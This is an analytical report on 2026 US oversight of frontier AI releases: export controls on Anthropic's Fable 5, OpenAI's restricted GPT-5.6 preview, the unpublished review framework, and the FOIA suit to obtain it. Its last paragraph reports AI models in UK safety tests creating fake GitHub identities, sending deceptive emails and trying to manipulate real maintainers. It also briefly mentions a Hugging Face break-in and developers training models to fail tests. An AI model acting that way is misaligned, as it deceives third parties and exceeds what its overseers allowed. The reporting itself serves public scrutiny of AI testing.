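On June 26 the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

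Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Anthropic announced the same day that it would give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Such access is voluntary under the framework, but Anthropic offered it while its best public model was under a legal ban. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that government pressure backs the voluntary system.

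### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to hold back a full launch of GPT-5.6, but no legal order required the company to comply. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

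OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default but called it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

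When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official disputed the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet Lutnick had said that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

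Both statements can be literally true. Fable 5 was under a legal restriction that the department had to lift, while OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 without breaking a law. But the official's description leaves out that for 13 days OpenAI sold its best model only to customers the government had accepted.

### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest case for calling this a licensing system, in an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He also wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) for the legal site Lawfare, so the two articles are one person's view. But people with quite different politics agree with him. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The libertarian Cato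 Institute (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

Some argue that no sensible company would risk declining a review, because developers know the government can stop a release by means other than the framework.

#### Export law and hosted models

The government has shown that it can stop a release in practice, but its legal power to do so is less certain. The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to require one company to get an export licence immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that they had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

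Export law applies readily to model weights. A company that sends weights abroad exports technology, and one that gives them to a foreign employee in Seattle makes a "deemed export" to that employee's home country. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't enough. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it excludes compiled software from deemed exports, although a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The essay also finds the letter odd, because officials cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict foreigners from every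 country.

The department could argue that access to a hosted model counts as a partial release, because a competitor can use the model's answers for distillation, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology. According to Just Security, a national security law site, a foreign adversary may be able to obtain controlled information through an API without having the weights. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign use could be justified only if the model's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

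The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a Washington court on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic disputed the directive but obeyed it within hours. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so even a company sure to win in court could lose much of the model's value while it waited. The weak legal basis therefore does little to reduce the pressure on developers, at least until a court rules.

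#### Whether developers cooperate because of the threat

Conner infers that the action against Anthropic persuaded OpenAI to accept limits two weeks later. The timeline only partly supports him, because OpenAI would evidently have cooperated in some form without the June 12 directive. It had said within days of the order that it would take part, and it had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June.

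OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer or that the release would start with around 20 customers. If the threat of an export control changed OpenAI's behaviour, it probably did so by making the company accept these stricter limits, which it openly disliked.

Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Tillipman points out that participants help write the rules, and that a working voluntary system is their best argument against a mandatory one. A company's cooperation alone is therefore weak evidence that it was coerced.

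#### Whether a closed developer could decline

Testing the argument would require finding a company that declined a review and seeing what happened to it. Google, Microsoft and xAI sold closed models without government review until their testing agreements of May 2026, according to The Next Web. Every major American frontier developer now takes part, Tom's Hardware reported. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, according to Fortune (2026). No leading American developer is publicly known to have skipped review for a closed frontier model since the order, though officials don't publish a list of the models they have tested.

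The government tested Fable 5 before its launch, so Anthropic isn't an example of a company that declined testing. According to Sacks, it refused a later request to withdraw the model. The case shows that a developer can submit to testing and still lose its model three days after release, but not that officials would punish a developer merely for declining to be tested.

The June directive may also have stemmed from the administration's months-long dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. The GPT-5.6 request showed that officials were willing to hold back another company's model, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thinks it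 settled whether Anthropic was a special case. It settled only part of that question, because officials asked OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic an order with a 90-minute deadline.

#### How it differs from a licence

Officials can keep a leading closed model off the general market for weeks, and developers plan their releases with that in mind. The evidence doesn't support calling this licensing, which normally also involves published requirements, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Ball complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a codified process in place of case-by-case decisions, which would bring the system closer to real licensing.

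The August framework may have supplied some of this, but the order behind it sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, the stage at which GPT-5.6 was held up. The order's 30-day limit applies to the government's access before those partners receive a model. The developer of Heron, an invented model, could give it to officials on January 30 and to the banks on March 1, as planned, and officials could still ask the developer to delay the April 12 public launch for as long as they liked.

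### Government contracts

The government is also a very large customer. Tillipman argues that agencies could make the review a requirement through their purchasing decisions, and that section 3(c) would not prevent this because a condition in a contract isn't a licence. Congress could set a purchasing standard, the White House could change the procurement rules, or a single agency could give bidders extra credit for having taken part. The last option is the least visible and is likely to come first, and an advantage for bidders can later become a minimum requirement.

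Federal guidance has become binding before. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became necessary in practice for selling those services to agencies, and later became law. Contractors can also pass such contract terms on to their suppliers, so a developer with no federal contract could be bound by them through a customer that has one.

Tillipman wrote about what agencies could do in June, before the framework existed. Her argument is strongest for OpenAI, Google and others that want federal business. They had reason to take it seriously after Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon grew into a government-wide order to stop using Anthropic's technology. A court temporarily blocked both that order and the supply-chain label. A closed developer with few customers in or near government would feel much less of this pressure.

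### Why a closed model is easier to stop

Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 everywhere within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If officials sent an American developer the same letter three days after it had published a model's weights, the company could only close its own hosted service and take down the file. Officials would then have to pursue each hosting company separately, and they couldn't rely on export law, which exempts published technology.

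The Council on Foreign Relations explains why even a limited order can cut off a hosted product for everyone. In theory Americans could still have used Fable 5, but quickly separating them from other users was nearly impossible. If a company checked its users' nationality in advance, it could obey a similar order and keep its verified American customers, and the government would have less power over its domestic sales.

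Export controls apply most clearly to the transfer of weights, which the developer of a closed model avoids anyway, and least clearly to hosted access, even though the developer can cut off that access immediately if told to.

Officials could ask the developer of an open-weight model to delay publishing it, as they asked OpenAI to wait. But because of the reported exemption, they might not know that a release was planned.

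### Penalties under binding laws

The European Union, California and New York have set duties and penalties by statute. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

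| Instrument | What the developer of a closed frontier model must do | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Nothing | None under the order | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026; August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
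| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents (large developers) | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement (large developers) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |

These penalties can be smaller than the cost of a shutdown. Suppose Heron's developer earns $2 billion a year, all of it from Heron. The largest EU fine would be $60 million, and California could seek $1 million for a violation. If the government took Heron offline for 19 days, as it did Fable 5, the company would lose about $104 million in sales. A company concerned only with money might therefore worry more about the voluntary American framework than about either statute.

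But the developer can learn from the statutes in advance which acts would bring a fine, and it can keep selling the model while it contests the fine, unless the Commission has also ordered a withdrawal. Anthropic had no comparable warning in June. According to its statement, the Commerce Department's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

### Bills in Congress

In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide a model is too dangerous for general access, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. One of them, Adam Schiff, has since proposed his own answer, the MONITOR Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three had become law as of December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government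 block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would change the most for closed developers. It would require them to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the preclearance that section 3(c) disclaims. A developer that declined a review would then be unable to release its model.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. It would give officials statutory power to block a model, as they did with Fable 5, but a developer might still not know in advance what it had to do to avoid a block.

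The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could see models that a company uses internally and never sells. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could matter a lot after the break-in at Hugging Face. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months.

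Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The June 12 directive would probably have failed that standard, at least on the evidence Anthropic describes. The standard is also stricter than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June, when he wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found to pose "unacceptable risks". The draft would override some state laws too, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

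None of these bills would necessarily stop officials from using export controls against a closed model. Officials could still send an "is informed" letter unless Congress also limited that power. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to restrictions on any model, including open-weight ones, whichever law officials rely on.

The reported terms of all four proposals depend on how advanced or dangerous a model is, not on who holds its weights. They would therefore probably cover open-weight models, unless the final definitions exclude them. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, works equally well for open and closed models, but the liability in the SAFE AI Act could be harsher for open developers, who might be held responsible for copies they can't monitor or switch off. The blocking powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft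 would work on a closed model at any time, but on an open one only until its weights were online. Blocking an open model in time would be especially hard under Anthropic's draft, because officials would first have to persuade a court.

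## What cannot be known while the US framework is unpublished

Executive Order 14409 is public, but the White House has declined to release any of the seven-page framework that agencies wrote under it, even in response to a lawsuit. The public knows about the framework only from anonymous accounts, which leave out much of what the developer of a closed model would need to know, such as what happens if a test goes badly and whether an updated version needs another review.

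### The classified test and the framework's text

The order classifies the hacking benchmark and threshold in section 3(a), but not the voluntary framework in section 3(b).

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it. Axios quotes the official as saying that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that later sued, treats this as an admission that the framework is unclassified. That is the natural reading, although the official spoke of "things" in general.

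If the White House published the framework's text but kept the benchmark classified, the developer of Heron, the invented closed model, could learn how the review works and what it would have to agree to. It still couldn't tell whether Heron was good enough at hacking to be covered. Some of its staff might not know even after a test. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the writer Merve Hickok's warning that developers without security clearance may not know how their own models scored.

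### Who has seen the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August 1 deadline, according to Axios. Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended the August 4 briefing, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when the framework was discussed, so a company that attended the briefing has not necessarily read the framework.

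Companies that were not invited had to rely on the press to learn about the rules. Open-source developers were largely uninvited, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). However, Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended. Protect Democracy told the court on September 1 that Congress had not seen the rules either.

It is unclear whether any allied government has seen the US framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and that Britain did not respond to several requests.

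### The public-records case

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from federal agencies, which may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions. On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

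Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry, because new models were going through the review every few weeks. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit the request by another route. The other two agencies missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request.

Ordinary requests can take much longer. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) describes several that Rothrock filed in mid-June about the export controls on Anthropic's models. The first agency to respond took 58 days, and its response only refused to speed up his request.

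Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching for the records by September 15 and to either produce them or justify withholding them by September 30. About a week later, a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework, as Stan reported.

The first records came from the science office and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them greyed out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

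On September 15, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information reports that the government had agreed in September to produce documents but then refused to release the key ones. In a letter of October 30, ONCD withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release.

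#### The grounds for withholding

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the exemptions the government claimed for each record.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (internal advice and legal privilege) |
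| Draft of the executive order, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

Exemption 1 is the most surprising of these to claim for the framework's text, because it covers only properly classified information and an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Someone may have classified the document later, which the rules allow in some circumstances even after a FOIA request. The seven pages may also repeat parts of the classified threshold. In that case the government would normally black out those lines and release the rest, but ONCD says it can't. According to its letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Judges usually give such statements considerable weight.

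For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with agencies. The Act could plausibly cover material from AI labs, but it seems less likely to cover an entire set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision, so it normally doesn't cover a policy the government has adopted. The White House had announced that the framework was complete and had shown it to outside companies. But Forlini described the document at the August 4 meeting as the current draft and was unsure whether it was final. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

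In the documents it had reviewed as of November 6, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims. A judge can read the records in private and order the government to release all or part of them.

### Details that are still missing

Some of the missing details are probably in the seven pages. Others may not exist, because even people briefed on the framework could not clearly define its main terms.

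| Missing detail | What the public knows | How firm it is | Unanswered question about closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "state of the art" | A covered model must be state of the art, but the term has no clear definition | Several unnamed sources agree | Does a closed model that ranks fourth qualify? |
| Definition of "open" | The framework leaves out open models | The exemption is well supported, but no source gives a definition | Is a model closed if its developer promises to publish the weights later? |
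| Updated models | Nothing | No source mentions them | Does each new version of a closed model need its own review? |
| Consequences of a bad result | The order gives officials no way to delay a release | Firm for the order, unknown for the framework | What happens if testers find a serious danger in a closed model on day 30? |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Officials clear partners from customer lists that labs submit | The government's own index of records | Why can one company use a closed model early when its competitor can't? |
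| Legal basis | The government points to a draft of the order | The government's own index of records | What law, if any, do officials rely on when they ask a developer to hold back a closed model? |

Publishing the framework would settle some of these points more fully than others. If it does not define "state of the art", publication would confirm that officials decide case by case. That would still help a company whose model ranks fourth, because it would know to ask the government instead of looking for a rule.

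#### Updated models

Developers often update closed models, sometimes without renaming them. Suppose Heron's developer finishes an improved version every six weeks. If each version needed a 30-day review, customers would get it about a month after it was finished. If officials reviewed only the original, the version on sale after six updates could be much better at hacking than the one they had tested.

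A sensible rule would probably require a new review only when an update adds significant hacking ability. Developers would then need to know how much counts as significant, and whether they or the government decides. California's requirement to publish a new report after a substantial change is also vague, but its text is public.

#### What a review looks for

The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, but a review could also examine how a model behaves during a test. Protect Democracy points out that outside safety researchers can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers and companies working to prevent another such incident don't know whether their work repeats the government's requirements, conflicts with them or fills a gap.

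#### Trusted partners

Until this summer, developers chose which customers got early access to a closed model. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing for its Mythos hacking model, and OpenAI did it through Daybreak. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the government would have to explicitly approve their lists of early customers.

The index of withheld records supports the report, since it lists messages to AI labs about cleared partners. White House officials have denied approving releases, which doesn't strictly conflict with approving partners. But if a developer can give a model only to customers on a government list, officials effectively control the first stage of its release.

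The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The government has published no criteria or list of partners, and it is unclear how a company applies. The only available figure, about 100 organisations, dates from June, when the Commerce Department let a limited group use Mythos 5 again during the export controls. Rothrock applies the figure to early access in general, but it may be a poor guide to the August framework.

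Suppose Heron's developer proposes giving six banks access and officials approve four. They may have rejected the other two for poor security, foreign ownership or their executives' criticism of the president. Neither the banks nor their customers could tell which. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, such as Britain's, whose AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models.

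#### Legal basis

According to Just Security, the order doesn't invoke a statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. A truly voluntary programme needs much less legal support, because developers can refuse officials' offers to test their models. The legal basis matters more if officials pressure a developer that declines.

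The government identified only one record on this question, a draft of the executive order dated nine days before the president signed it. The draft includes a discussion of legal authority involving ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government apparently found no separate legal analysis of the finished framework, though another office may hold one.

### The case for secrecy

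The White House has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework private. Forlini mentions national security and a wish to avoid input from outside experts as possible reasons. The government's claims in the lawsuit suggest others.

Developers might train models to fail known tests, which is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the threshold too, but Protect Democracy has not asked for either. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, would publish more than Protect Democracy is requesting. In an article that Hendrix cites, he calls for public, standardised testing tools and argues that trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of adversaries seeing them.

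Keeping the framework unpublished does little to stop developers from exploiting a loophole in it, such as a clause exempting any company that promises an open release. The companies at the August 4 briefing include most of those with a model worth reviewing, and they would presumably have heard about such a clause already. The secrecy mainly prevents people who weren't briefed from pointing out the loophole.

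The government has a better case for protecting the partner records. A list of the companies that hold an unreleased hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal access to it, and a lab's customer list would help its competitors. Labs might also submit shorter lists if they expected them to become public. The risk of theft could also justify blacking out any passages on where the government stores models and who can access them.

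The government could keep customer names and test details secret without withholding all 60 pages. It could still publish the definition of a covered model, the criteria for partners and the steps after a bad test result. Officials may also want to be able to change the framework quickly, since in August they were already considering extending it to open models. They could still do so if they published each version with a date.

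### Harms described in court

Protect Democracy supported its case with sworn statements from people who said the secrecy was hurting them. The most concrete is from Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, the small legal-software company that sued over the June export controls. He learned of the controls when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. Two of his engineers were using the model, and he had four large projects under way himself. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, but he says such a product would have gone offline immediately.

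Legion dropped its case after the government lifted the controls, but Rothrock still doesn't know why Legion lost access while a limited group of other organisations got it back early. He is considering whether to assign some of his few engineers to work on backup systems, such as models from other suppliers or models run on Legion's own machines. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely another shutdown is. He also doesn't know whether it is safe to hire in Canada, where all his other developers are based, because the June order barred foreign nationals.

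The shutdown happened under export law, before the framework existed, and the framework may not cover export controls. Even if it were published, Rothrock might not learn when the government would act again. But he could learn whether a developer's participation makes a shutdown less likely and whether business customers get any warning. Both would help him choose which closed model to build on.

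Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes Tom Chavez, an investor at the start-up studio super{set}, who argues that secret rules favour established companies because new ones have no government-relations staff and no access to private meetings. He says that in more than 25 years he had never had to invest in an industry whose main federal rules he couldn't read.

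Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures invests in companies that check whether AI systems are safe and comply with regulations. He says investors can put a price on strict rules if they know them, but not on unknown ones. The companies also can't design their products around the government's checks, because they don't know what it checks.

The investors' evidence is weaker than Rothrock's. They mostly predict harm, and in the passages Protect Democracy quotes, they don't name a company that failed to raise money or a product that had to be redesigned. Chavez was about to finance two new AI companies when he made his statement, so the secrecy had not stopped him from investing. Bohm's companies would also gain customers if the government published detailed requirements. Still, if the secrecy kept someone from founding a company, there would be little evidence of it, and it is hard to dispute the investors'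 basic point that people outside the briefings have less information than people inside.

State legislators have a similar problem. Josh Becker, a California state senator, says that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". His example is SB 813, a bill to create AI standards on cybersecurity, model autonomy and exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data, including a model's weights, out of a system). The federal framework may cover the same subjects. Without reading it, legislators can't tell whether their bill would make the developer of a closed model run the same test twice or meet conflicting standards.

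#### Favouritism

Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, wanted to investigate whether the framework had favoured government insiders or donors. He says he couldn't because he had neither a list of participants nor criteria to compare it with. He does not claim that any favouritism has occurred. People who have seen the documents are expected to keep the contents confidential, so interviewing them is a poor substitute for the documents and may put them at legal risk.

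In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how others could use their technology. The accusation is a reason to look for favouritism, but it doesn't establish that officials chose partners unfairly. Rothrock suggests that the records might show officials applied fair criteria evenly. If so, secrecy prevents the White House from showing that it chose fairly.

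#### Critics from different sides

The secrecy has annoyed people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its decisions. Nolan reports all three views.

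They would want different rules, but each would need to read the current ones to argue for a change. Members of Congress are also writing bills on frontier AI without knowing whether the framework already does part of what they propose.

### What other governments publish

The European Union, California and Britain all keep some information about closed models confidential, but they publish far more than the White House has. A company can use the European Commission's guidelines to work out whether its model is covered, though the technical documentation that developers prepare for regulators is not public.

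The full text of California's SB 53 is public, but developers' summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The White House could likewise publish its seven-page framework with sensitive details removed and describe what it left out and why.

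The EU and California are enforcing laws, which a government can hardly keep secret from the companies that must obey them. The White House could reply that a voluntary framework is more like a contract, which governments often keep private. But when three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test their models, NIST announced the agreements and named the companies. The government has not released a comparable list for the August framework.

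Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison, because it also tests closed models for hacking ability. It publishes results for named models and describes its tests in general terms, for example as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, so readers learn roughly what it measures without seeing the solutions.

The institute has also published findings that reflect badly on the models and on its own precautions. Nolan reports that the 19 unauthorised actions in its July tests included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sending deceptive emails and trying to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute's researchers acknowledged that they didn't fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and the institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. It disclosed all this within weeks. If American officials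 saw the same behaviour during a 30-day review, no published rule would require them to tell anyone outside the process.
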